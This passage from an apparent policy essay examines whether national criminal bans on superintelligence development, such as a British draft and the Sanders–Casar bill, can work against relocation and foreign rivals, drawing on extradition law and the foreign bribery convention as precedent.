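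The objection combines two problems. The first is that a company might move abroad to escape the law. Moving a frontier project is difficult because it needs thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and staff willing to go. Congress could also make the law apply to Americans abroad. The second problem is that a foreign rival might build the system, and neither extradition nor a longer sentence would do much to prevent that.

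Scher and colleagues, who support an international ban, estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought even an agreement between the United States and China would fail, probably within a couple of years, if nobody enforced it in other countries. These are estimates of how long others would take to reach the American frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is. But the estimates make it very hard to defend a national ban as a complete solution.

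ControlAI calls its bill a first step toward an international agreement, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. There is also a good legal reason to start with domestic law. Under the dual criminality rule, extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so without an AI offence Britain could become a refuge for people who break another country's law. Once it has one, its courts can extradite suspects to any treaty partner with a similar crime.

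The duties to negotiate are much weaker than the criminal provisions. Section 32 of the British draft requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban but sets no deadline. Section 33 requires talks with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It requires talks with other governments only if the Home Secretary considers it appropriate, so a minister could comply without speaking to China. An annual report to Parliament would have to cover the risk of evasion across borders, which would at least show whether projects were leaving Britain.

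The US Constitution leaves treaty negotiations to the president, so Congress could not force an unwilling president to negotiate seriously. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders urged him to discuss a ban with President Xi Jinping anyway. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, wants an enforceable deal with China but has not endorsed the bill's ban.

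The law on foreign bribery shows that a national crime can lead to a treaty. Congress made it a crime to bribe foreign officials in 1977, and American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals whose governments allowed bribes. In 1988, Congress asked the president to seek an international agreement. In 1997, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and several other countries signed a convention requiring each to make foreign bribery a crime. Under the convention, a country that refuses to extradite one of its own citizens must send the case to its own prosecutors. AI companies under a national ban would have the same reason to want their rivals bound, although they might find it easier to lobby for repeal. The convention was signed twenty years after the American law passed, while Scher and colleagues think an American pause would provide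 a head start of six months.
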